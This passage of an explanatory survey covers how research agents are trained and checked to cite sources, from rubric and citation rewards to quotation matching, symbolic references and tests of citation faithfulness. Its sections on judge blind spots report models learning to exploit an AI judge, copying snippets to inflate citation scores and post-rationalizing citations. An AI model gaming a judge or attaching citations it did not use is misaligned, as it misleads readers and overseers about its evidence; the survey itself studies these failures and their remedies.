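| Step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Step 1,900 | Still off | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Step 4,000 | On again since step 3,350 | 90.5% | 71.6% |

The decline between steps 1,000 and 1,900 is small, and evaluations of the same version can differ by nearly a point. The run also had several outages when the researchers' credit with a search provider ran out, so the missing reward may not be the only cause. Still, the most likely explanation is that the reward helps to establish good citation, which then declines slowly without it.

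### What the judge overlooks

Both the rubric and the citation reward depend on a language model's judgement. If that model accepts an unsupported claim, training rewards the claim as if it were supported, and so favours any wording that makes such mistakes more likely.

Suppose the judge misses 5% of unsupported claims, and all eight attempts at a question contain one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is

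1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

When a judge mistakenly approves an attempt, that attempt scores higher than the others, so the model becomes more likely to write that way again. DR Tulu's main run scored about a million attempts, so even rare mistakes had many chances to influence the model. A judge's error rate can therefore be much higher on text from a model trained against it than on ordinary text.

A reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour when the judge makes no mistakes. Copying from a snippet is an easy way to raise citation scores, as it was for the systems that summarised news articles. Shao and colleagues say their changing criteria can detect and penalise verbatim copying done to maximise citation precision, but they don't report how often it happened or how much the criteria reduced it.

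They demonstrate the mechanism on a different fault. In a small experiment, they trained a model repeatedly on a single request for a survey article, and some of its attempts contained irrelevant Python code. GPT-4.1 wrote criteria that penalised the code, which then became rarer than in a run with a single fixed criterion. This works only on faults that the model writing the criteria can detect. It also has trouble with a fault that all eight attempts share equally, because the software drops any criterion on which they all score the same.

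A higher training score may not mean better reports. A model that skipped the imitation stage reached a higher training reward than the one that included it, but did far worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks reward different things, and that models may learn to score well with the particular judge used in training.

The improvement in citations probably isn't an illusion of this kind, because training used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, while ScholarQA-CS2 used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from another company. A trick that works only on the first judge wouldn't raise scores from the second, though both could make the same mistakes. Human checks of the trained model's citations would be stronger evidence.

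Using a weaker judge lowered the average score only slightly. When Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, both wrote and applied the criteria, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the two GPT models.

A judge's instructions can also cause it to miss unsupported claims. In one evaluation on questions about genetic diseases, Shao and colleagues told the judge to count a source as supporting a claim if only its title was available and suggested that the paper was relevant. But a judge can't tell what a study found from a title such as "Clinical and genetic characterization of CACNA1A-related disease".

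### Requiring a chain of evidence

Many search agents train on puzzles with short answers, where the usual reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent can earn the full reward by following only the last clue or two. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), which also give credit for documenting how the clues lead to the answer.

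Take the question "In which city was the woman born who shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband, who later died in a street accident?" A language model splits it into statements with blanks for the hidden names:

1. The woman was born in the city.
2. The woman shared the 1903 physics prize with the man.
3. The woman was married to the man.
4. The man died in a street accident.

A statement earns credit only if the agent's final response names everyone and everything in it, the cited pages fully support it with those names filled in, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer. Suppose the agent answers "Warsaw", names Marie Curie, and then names another man who died in a street accident. Even if a page supports statement 4 about him, the statement earns no credit because nothing links him to Curie or Warsaw. The agent gets credit only for statement 1, for a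 score of 1/4.

The full reward combines this share with the correctness of the answer:

R = (1 − α) · C + α · C · (S / S_max)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent documented it. S is the share of statements that earn credit, and S_max is the highest S among the attempts at the same question. The researchers set α to 0.3, so the response above earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.775 if another attempt documented all four statements.

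Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The table shows the larger model's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The last three columns are averages over a subset of questions that all three versions answered correctly, with about 10.1 statements per question.

| Training of the 30B model | Accuracy | Pages cited | Statements supported | Statements connected to the answer |
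|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.5% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Plus a reward for correct answers | 18.9% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Plus the CaRR reward | 24.8% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

An agent rewarded only for correct answers documented less of its reasoning than one trained by imitation alone, and it was less accurate when allowed long searches. Whether such a reward makes citations faithful is a separate question. CaRR improved both documentation and accuracy, but even in its correct answers, a connected chain covered only about half of the statements.

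The researchers then removed parts of the reward from the 4-billion-parameter model's training. Without the requirement that statements connect to the answer, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 6.3 percentage points on four benchmarks, because the model learned to find names that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. Rewarding documentation on wrong answers as well lowered accuracy more, by 4.2 to 13.7 points. When few attempts were correct, some wrong ones scored above the group's average, so the training reinforced them.

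Another safeguard limits the judge to 20 cited web pages, to stop the agent from citing everything it finds. Zhang and colleagues don't report what happens without this limit. The judge can look for support anywhere in the cited pages, so the agent isn't penalized for attaching the right page to the wrong sentence.

The judge's verdicts matched human ones on 95.1% of 164 statements. But the statements came from ten transcripts of the model before reinforcement learning, when it had not yet had a chance to learn what the judge overlooks. Repeating the check on transcripts from the fully trained model would have been more informative.

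### Writing the criteria from the evidence

Criteria written for an existing question can miss what the evidence shows. In DeepRubric, Zhu and colleagues collect the evidence and set the criteria before writing the question. They retrieve documents about a topic and have a language model split the topic into narrower questions, each with its own documents. Repeating this gives a tree of about 55 questions, three levels deep. The model then turns selected questions at the ends of the branches into criteria and writes one broad research question that covers them. A second model checks that the documents support the criteria and that the question asks for what the criteria reward.

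The finished examples have seven criteria on average. About 58% of the criteria concern facts and come with supporting documents. The rest concern comparison and reasoning and come with no documents, so the judge has less evidence to use when scoring them. The rubric accounts for half of the reward, citation quality for a fifth, and format and the use of search tools for the rest.

Zhu and colleagues tested the criteria by taking reports on 750 questions and replacing three to five facts in each, such as names or dates, with plausible errors. The same judge scored the original and altered versions. It failed to score the original higher in 46 cases (6.1%) when it used criteria from the evidence tree, and in 99 (13.2%) when it used criteria written from the question and a web search.

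This is the clearest measurement of a remedy for a judge's blind spots, and the improvement is large. However, nobody designed the errors to escape the judge, whereas reinforcement learning favours errors that do. Each altered report also had at least three errors, and a report with only one would probably be harder to detect.

The trained DeepRubric model, also based on Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 68.2 for DR Tulu at step 1,900, after about 9,700 GPU-hours. The final version of DR Tulu averaged 69.8 on the same benchmarks.

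It scored 91.5% on citation precision and 72.2% on recall on ScholarQA-CS2, about the same as DR Tulu. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on transcripts that GPT-5.1 wrote for 200 questions took about three GPU-hours and raised precision from 53.7% to 83.9% and recall from 40.3% to 61.4%. A developer may therefore get most of the improvement in citations by training a model to imitate a strong one, without the risk that it learns to exploit a judge.

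### Rewarding a match instead of support

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, AttriCite, to identify a hidden citation in a passage from a scientific paper. The model has only five actions, which include searching Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific literature, and reading what it finds. The reward is 1 if it selects the paper that the author cited and 0 otherwise. Software checks this by comparing identifiers, or titles where the identifiers differ, without judging whether the paper supports the passage, so persuasive wording can't affect the result.

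AttriCite's model may select only a paper it has retrieved, and the software rejects identifiers that don't resolve, so the model cannot invent a reference however badly training goes. DR Tulu's training only penalises such identifiers, so its model can still produce them.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 350 passages from 2024 papers and tested it on 299 from 2025. Training raised its accuracy at finding the right paper from 49.4% to 59.8%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% with the same tools, and Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model from Google, scored 72.0%. Searching for the passage's first eight content words and taking the top result found the right paper 35.5% of the time. That figure may overstate how well simple searches work, because the researchers kept only passages from which a simple query could find the target among the top 20 results.

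Most of the improvement came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results in 68.1% of cases, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. On 143 passages from biomedicine, a field absent from the training set, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%.

The researchers also tried a bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in the search results, even if the model didn't choose it. With 350 training passages, the bonus cut accuracy to 52.0%. With 1,000 passages it made no clear difference (58.3% with the bonus and 59.0% without), so the experiment doesn't settle whether such partial credit is harmful in general.

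Removing the judge also removes the check that a cited paper supports the claim. In an audit of 100 passages, the cited paper directly supported the claim in 68 cases and partly supported it in five. Another 20 citations only gave background, six pointed to related work and one was unclear. For 15 passages, the reviewers could name another plausible citation, but a model that chose it would have scored zero.

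In one test passage, the author credits FlashAttention, a method for running transformers faster, with using less memory, and cites the paper on its second version. Both the trained and the untrained model chose the original paper in all three runs. The benchmark counts this as an error, although the original paper's title includes the phrase "Fast and Memory-Efficient Exact Attention".

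## Quotations and references that software can check

AttriCite's reward needs no judge because software can compare two identifiers without understanding the text. Software can check finished answers in the same way. If an answer contains an exact quotation or a pointer to a database entry, a program can easily confirm that the quoted words are in the source or that the value is in the database. The reader still has to do the rest of the check.

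In the answer about Marie Curie, "1867" can be a pointer to the birth year in a Nobel Prize record, and "Warsaw", "1903" and "1911" can be pointers too. But no record has a field for "most important woman in the history of science". A model could quote the report of the BBC History poll, and software could confirm that the quoted words are on the page, but the quotation wouldn't support the claim because the poll wasn't about science.

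### Training a model to quote

Large models memorise a good deal of their training text. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, use this memorisation to make models quote Wikipedia without retrieval. Their method, Quote-Tuning, needs a fast way to test whether a string occurs anywhere in a trusted corpus.

The software uses a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string from the corpus, it runs several functions that each turn the string into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the corpus doesn't contain the string. If all are 1, it almost certainly does, although other strings may have set the same bits by chance. The filter is quick and compact, but it doesn't record which article a quotation comes from.

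The quoting score, QUIP, applies this test to every stretch of 25 characters in a text x:

QUIP(x) = (25-character stretches of x that occur in the corpus) / (all 25-character stretches of x)

For each of 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google, the model writes several answers. The software looks for two answers of about the same length, one of which scores clearly higher. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the pair with the highest average score, and if none does, it drops the question. In one pair, both answers correctly explain that *Jeopardy!* is older than *Wheel of Fortune*, but the preferred answer scores 31.4% and the other 2.0%.

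Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It minimises

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the answer that quotes more and y⁻ the one that quotes less. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give an answer to the question, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the answer that quotes more. Nobody labels anything by hand, and truth plays no part in the score.

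The table gives QUIP scores for Llama 2 7B, with the chat version used for the two sets of questions. "Best of 32" means the untrained model wrote 32 attempts and the software kept the one with the highest score.

| Task | Before | Best of 32 | After Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions, as in training | 34.9% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| ELI5 questions from Reddit | 26.8% | 37.6% | 41.4% |
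| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7% | 47.9% | 59.2% |

The best-known result, a gain of 130%, comes from the last row. Each prompt there was the opening of a Wikipedia passage, which encourages the model to continue with Wikipedia text. On the Google questions, the gain was 56%, and for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, it was 30%. Even after training, a little under half of a typical answer to a Google question matched nothing in the corpus, so a reader would have to check that part another way.

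The answers didn't get noticeably worse. Their overlap with reference answers rose slightly on the Google questions and fell slightly on ELI5, and scores on four general benchmarks dropped by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%. Some of this gain came from caution, since the share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, but the share that were both truthful and informative still rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to Wikipedia's reliability, which is plausible, since GopherCite quoted whatever pages Google returned and did badly on the same benchmark.

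A high QUIP score doesn't show that a sentence is a quotation, however. Suppose the corpus contains these two true sentences:

- Marie Curie was a physicist who was born in Warsaw.
- Henri Becquerel was a physicist who was born in Paris.

The false sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist who was born in Paris" scores 100%. The two true sentences share a run of more than 25 characters, so every 25-character stretch of the false sentence occurs in one or the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats many short quotations like a few long ones, and suggest rewarding length in future work. An interface could also show where each unbroken quotation begins and ends, so that readers could see where the two sentences were joined.

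### Letting software fill in the words

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) give the model a table of data and have it write field names where the values should go. Its draft of the first sentence about Curie might read "Marie Curie was born in `birth.city` in `birth.year`", with marks around the field names. A program then substitutes "Warsaw" and "1867", so the model can't misquote them. A reader who hovers over "1867" sees which field it came from.

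A placeholder can also contain a calculation. In a summary of a basketball game, the model can write a placeholder that adds the scores from the first two quarters, and the half-time score then links to both. "The Curies received half of the prize" could likewise link to their two quarter shares, so the reader can see which entries the half was calculated from.

A reference can produce the right value but point to the wrong field. If a player scored 30 points in 30 minutes, a reference to the minutes puts the right number in a sentence about points. Three of the researchers examined the references in 20 basketball summaries each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that more than 99.5% pointed to the right field. They also tried adding links to finished text by searching the table for each value in it. Only 35% and 46% of those links were right, because many fields contain the same small numbers.

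Writing in placeholders is harder for a weak model. On 32 questions about companies, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% when it used placeholders. GPT-4's share fell from 94% to 88%, or to 91% when it wrote ordinary prose first and then converted it. Both models are now old, so the drop is probably smaller with current models.

The researchers also tested whether the links help people. Sixty participants each compared four summaries, two with links and two without, with the game statistics. In some summaries, the researchers had swapped one reference for another whose value was within 2 of the correct value. With links, participants took 20% less time to decide whether a summary contained an error, and they rated the task 14% easier. They were no better at finding the errors, but they felt 5% more confident in their answers.

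The time saved is a real benefit, but it is surprising that accuracy did not improve, because swapped references are the errors that links should reveal most directly. The researchers planted no errors in the words around the numbers, where links help less. They warn that wrong prose around a correct reference makes text "verifiable but incorrect".

Anthropic offers developers a similar feature for documents, called Citations, which was new in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic's new Citations API*). Software splits the supplied documents into sentences before the model reads them (Anthropic, 2025). The model attaches pointers to its claims in a fixed format, and the software looks up each pointer and copies out the text it refers to. For a plain text file, the software also returns the positions of that text's first and last characters, and for a PDF, the page numbers.

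Because the software extracts the quoted text, Anthropic describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee covers only the citations that appear, so a developer who requests a list of values may get some without citations. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation advises checking for this. Anthropic also reports that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most developers' own methods, but the figure comes from an internal evaluation that the announcement doesn't describe in detail.

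### Marking numbers as verified

A reader who sees a number in an answer usually can't tell whether it came from a database or from the model's weights. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the interface should show the difference. Each record that a data service sends to the model has an identifier, a quantity, a place, a year, a value and a unit. The model must tag every number it takes from a record with that record's identifier. Before the answer appears, the interface compares each tagged number with its record.

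If a tagged number matches its record, the interface marks it and notes the source. If it doesn't match, the interface shows a warning. Untagged numbers get no mark, even if they are right. A tick written by the model doesn't count as a mark, because marks come only from the interface's own comparison. Despite the system's name, a mark shows that a number matches a record, not that it has been formally proved.

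Developers can require numbers to match exactly, or they can allow rounding, other units such as thousands, or a margin of error if the text includes a word like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote "5.69%", and the interface showed a warning because the rule required an exact match. That rule suits drug doses, but most readers of economic statistics would find it too strict.

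The rounding rule has the opposite fault. As Solatorio defines it, a number passes if

round(displayed value) = round(recorded value)

Suppose the recorded value is 5.7 and the check rounds both the recorded and displayed numbers to whole numbers. A displayed "6" passes, as intended, but so does "6.4", because it also rounds to 6. The check would reject "6.4" if it rounded only the recorded value and required the displayed number to equal the result.

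Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a record under the chosen rule, and that a stricter rule never adds marks. The proofs don't cover the words around the number. If the model wrote "Inflation in the Philippines was 5.7%" and attached the identifier of the growth record, the number would still get the mark. In a milder case from the demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, though nothing in the record marks the figure as a projection. A more lenient rule would have verified the number without checking that phrase.

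The system also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio reports that prompting or light fine-tuning gets models to do this with "reasonable recall" in early experiments, but gives no figures. The system does not currently cover ratios and totals.

### What a match guarantees

A successful match shows that particular words or a particular value appear in a given place. Designs differ in the place checked and in the errors that can go undetected.

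| Design | What a match establishes | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Quote-Tuning | Each 25-character stretch occurs somewhere in the corpus | A false sentence spliced from true ones |
| Symbolic references | The value comes from the named field | The sentence describes the value as something else |
| Citations | The cited text is in the document at that position | The cited text doesn't support the claim |
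| Proof-Carrying Numbers | The number matches the tagged record under the chosen rule | The model tagged the wrong record |

None of these matches shows that the source is right, that the passage is relevant, that the model chose it fairly, or that the answer draws a correct conclusion from it. Suppose a page says, "Many people believe that Marie Curie discovered X-rays, but Wilhelm Röntgen did so in 1895." A model could write that, according to this page, "Marie Curie discovered X-rays". The quotation would match the page exactly, even though the full sentence contradicts the claim.

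A system could make whole sentences the smallest unit that a model can quote, as Anthropic's feature does with plain text. The reader would then see the words "many people believe" and the correction. But a whole sentence can mislead too. If a report reads, "The drug halved the risk of stroke. It also doubled the risk of fatal bleeding," a model could answer a question about the drug's safety by quoting only the first sentence. Showing the surrounding paragraph would help a reader who looks at it. But if the bleeding risk were in another report, the system would have to search for contrary evidence, which it can't do by comparing strings.

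Another reply is to add an entailment model or a judge that decides whether the quotation supports the claim. The system then combines a mechanical check, which is almost never wrong, with a judgement that is sometimes wrong. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies both checks to clinical claims that language models backed with quotations. A program first discarded quotations that weren't exact, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the rest supported their claims.

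| Model | Claims judged | Supported (strict standard) | Supported (lenient standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 207 | 36.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 418 | 62.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 563 | 79.0% | 99.8% |

Every claim in the table comes with at least one exact quotation, so the gap between the two standards suggests that most quotations were on topic but didn't establish everything in the sentence. A language model made these judgements, and the exact percentages depend on that model, but it would have to be wrong very often for its errors to explain a figure of 36.2%.

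Two of the models did worse on longer claims. GPT-4.1-mini met the strict standard on 44.2% of claims under 25 words and 26.2% of those of 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4-mini the figures were 77.2% and 51.5%. A long sentence usually asserts several things, and a quotation may cover only one of them, so developers could ask for shorter claims with a quotation for each. GPT-5-mini's rate hardly changed with length, at 80.9% and 79.0%, which suggests that a model can also learn to quote enough to support a long claim.

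### Refusing every step without evidence

All these designs let the model write freely around the parts that software checks. The system in *An Interaction Language Model* (Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) answers only with chains of terms from a fixed list of 782. Each chain explains how one physical phenomenon leads to another in the field of molecular diffusion. The system accepts a chain only if every step is already in a graph of 635 links that the researchers built from published papers.

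To build the graph, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the papers paragraph by paragraph and list statements of cause and effect, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The weight of a link from u to v is

w(u, v) = (number of papers with the link) + (sum of the confidences)

Dividing the weight of the link from u to v by the total weight of all links that leave u gives a score p(u → v). The score is the share of the evidence about u's effects that points to v, not the probability that u causes v. A separate, small sequence model proposes chains between a given start and end, and the software checks each step against the graph.

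For example, the system connects "temperature gradient" to "mass transfer" through "diffusion". Twelve paragraphs support the link from temperature gradient to diffusion, and five support the link from diffusion to mass transfer. The user gets a report with each link's score, up to three supporting paragraphs quoted word for word, and the main alternatives to each step. The alternatives partly address the problem of selective quotation, since the reader can see what else the evidence supported.

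The system produced an acceptable chain for 34 of 36 ordinary questions, and Claude Opus 4.7, answering without the graph, did so for 33. For another 31 questions, the researchers chose a start and an end that the graph shouldn't connect. The system refused 26 of these (83.9%), or 29 (93.5%) with Claude Opus 4.7 as an additional referee. Claude without the graph refused none. When asked how a surface reaction leads to adsorption, it wrote a fluent four-step chain that reverses the accepted order of events.

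The comparison favors the graph because Ganguly and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the graph lacked a supported path, and Claude had no information about what the graph lacked. Only 145 of the 983 papers they collected contributed any links, so a link may be missing just because it doesn't appear in those 145 papers. The system also wrongly answered five questions, which is puzzling because a system that moves only along links shouldn't be able to connect two terms with no path between them. The most likely explanation is that the graph did contain weak paths. The referee rejected three of the five chains as implausible, but it also rejected good chains, and the score on the 36 ordinary questions fell from 34 to 29.

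A supported link can also be wrong, since a language model extracted it. As with atomic facts, checking links one at a time can also miss an error in how they fit together. For example, the evidence that temperature gradients drive diffusion comes from settings as different as methane in coal and carbon dioxide in porous liquids, and the evidence for the next link may come from still other conditions, so the chain can be wrong even if each link is right.

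The strictness greatly reduces coverage. On 39 questions with unfamiliar terms, including synonyms, misspellings and words from other fields, the system behaved correctly on 43.6% and Claude on 84.6%. The system resolved only one of the 14 synonyms, which included "apparent viscosity" for "viscosity". The sequence model can propose only the 204 terms that occur in its training chains. The system failed all eight questions that started from a term outside that set, even though the graph already contained a one-step answer to each.

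## Whether the model used the source it cites

*Citation faithfulness* means that the model relied on the cited source when it produced the claim, whereas citation support depends only on the claim and the text of the source. A program can confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page, and a judge can decide whether the page supports the claim, but neither check shows whether the model used the page.

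Suppose a system with retrieval answers that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and cites a page. Either property can hold without the other:

| | The page supports the claim | The page doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on the page | The page gives Warsaw as her birthplace, and the model took the answer from it | The page mentions only that she went to school in Warsaw, and the model inferred that she was born there |
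| The model didn't rely on the page | The model produced "Warsaw" from its weights and cited the page because it agrees | The model produced "Warsaw" from its weights and cited a page on the city's nightlife because it contains the word |

In the bottom row, the model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization* and counts a citation as faithful only if the source both influenced the claim and supports it, as in the top-left cell. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cells of the left-hand column, so they can't tell the two cases apart by comparing the answer with the cited page.

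In some systems, the model writes its answer first and a separate program then searches for pages that support it. These systems post-rationalize by design, because the pages can't have influenced the answer. A model that reads passages before answering and writes its own citations may have relied on the passages it cites, but the design doesn't guarantee that it did.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

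Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages. Command R+ first writes an answer without citations, then a version with citations, each attached to a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin".

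The researchers took a cited phrase, appended it to a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. For example, the words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage give no information about which penguin is the largest. If the model then cites that passage for the phrase, it is probably matching words rather than pointing to where it found the answer.

When the phrase was in a randomly chosen passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but never cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

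The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current systems in general. But the experiment measured only how often one model cited one kind of passage after the researchers had tampered with it. The figure also excludes the roughly one-third of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

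The test detects citations that follow surface wording, which is a reason to doubt them but doesn't establish where the answer came from. A model could fail the test even if it took its answer from the right passage, because it chose the citation by matching words. A model that answered entirely from memory could also pass by ignoring the planted phrase. The failure rate therefore isn't the share of ordinary citations that the model attached without using the source.

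### A reproduction with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. The researchers planted four consecutive words from the model's own sentence in another document. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

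They also added a control, which runs the model on the same passages without the planted words. Subtracting the control removes citations that the model would have made anyway:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

For passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the software always picks the most likely token, so the model repeats its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, the measured rate was only 0.2%.

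The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a scorer checks only whether the new answer cites the passage anywhere, the rate after planting is 79% to 90%, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization. Without planting, the rate is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that the model had cited. A scorer therefore has to check which sentence each citation belongs to.

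The same study compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a retrieved passage it hadn't cited before.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
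| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan say that about one in seven of the base model's citations on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. That matches the rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia sets is 145 out of 1,123, or about one in eight.

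None of the agents was measurably more faithful than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse. This is expected, since the reward doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer is correct. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search. An agent might cite differently when it has chosen the documents itself.

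Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation for their results. The prompt told the models to answer using only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words, so a model that cites it may be following instructions. The researchers haven't checked by hand how often this happened.

### Why the two estimates differ

On Natural Questions, which both studies used, the rate for relevant but uncited passages was 57% in Wallat and colleagues' study and 14.0% in Khan and Bhuyan's. The control can't explain this difference, because it subtracts nothing from this version of the test. Part of the difference arises because Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those in which the phrase reappeared. If none of the omitted answers cited the planted passage, including them would lower the 57% to between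 36% and 40%.

The models and the planted phrases also differed, but the number of citations allowed may matter more. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the planted passage and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original. Neither study tested this explanation, but the results for unrelated passages fit it. Citing those passages is hard to justify under either format, and the rates were close, at 12% and 10.8%.

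### Removing and swapping passages

A more direct test of whether a model relied on a passage is to take the passage away. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the score for a document d and a claim c as

score(d, c) = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

The score fails when sources overlap. If two pages give Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, removing either one changes nothing, so each scores zero even if the model relied on them.

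*ContextCite* (2024) deals with overlap by removing many random combinations of sources, usually sentences. For each combination, the software computes the probability that the model would write its original response. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a linear model:

log-odds of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is that source's score. Suppose two pages about Curie, A and B, are each enough to make the model confident.

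| Pages kept | Probability of "Warsaw" | Log-odds | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| A | 95% | 3 | 2.25 |
| B | 95% | 3 | 2.25 |
| A and B | 95% | 3 | 3.75 |

The best fit has b = 0.75 and a weight of 1.5 for each page, so both pages get credit. The estimates are off by 0.75 in every row because a sum of weights can't represent the fact that either page is enough on its own. ContextCite itself also pushes small weights to zero, so a long document yields a short list of influential sentences. It needs many extra runs of the model. *SelfCite* (2025), for example, compares its own method with ContextCite at 32 and 256 random removals.

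A source can influence an answer without supporting it. A page on Warsaw's nightlife might raise the probability of "Warsaw" merely because it contains the word. The model may also have used a page whose weight is near zero. A model that learned Curie's birthplace in training would write "Warsaw" with or without the page, but it might still copy the answer from the page when it is there. Removing a source tests whether it was necessary for the answer, which is a stricter condition than whether the model used it.

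Changing a fact on the page can help show whether the model used the page or answered from memory. If a researcher changes "Warsaw" to "Kraków" and the model then answers "Kraków", it used the page, regardless of what it already knew. If it still answers "Warsaw", the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have read the altered page and rejected it as wrong.

### Evidence from inside the model

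Researchers with access to a model's weights can also trace how retrieved documents influenced an answer without changing the documents. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) presents MIRAGE, which looks for places where the retrieved text shifted the model's predictions. It then finds the words responsible using gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input. Unlike an outside entailment model, which can find only a plausible source, this method examines the computation that produced the answer.

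The process that determines whether a model cites a source may also be separate from the one that produces its answer. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Cite?* by running Llama-3.1-8B twice on each of a set of questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the probability of opening a citation relative to ending the sentence.

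The question is identical in both runs, but replacing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those that mattered most. The researchers infer that the model cites largely because a name in the question also appears in the document, and that citing may happen alongside answering rather than depend on it.

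That would explain why planted words attract citations. But the evidence comes from one small model and sentences built on a single template, and the experiment traced the decision to cite, not the source of the answer. Strengthening the components it identified restored over 90% of missing citations on simple questions. On questions that need several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

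### Turning the removal test into a reward

SelfCite trains a model to cite by using its own probabilities as the score. A good citation E should be sufficient, so that the model would still write its response R from the cited sentences alone. It should also be necessary, so that R becomes less likely without them. If C is the whole context, the two requirements combine into one reward:

reward = log P(R | E only) − log P(R | C without E)

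In the example with two pages, citing only page A gives a reward of zero, because the model is equally confident with B alone. Citing both pages gives log(0.95 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64. The software can use the reward to choose among candidate citations or to train the model to produce better ones. Neither use requires human labels or a judge.

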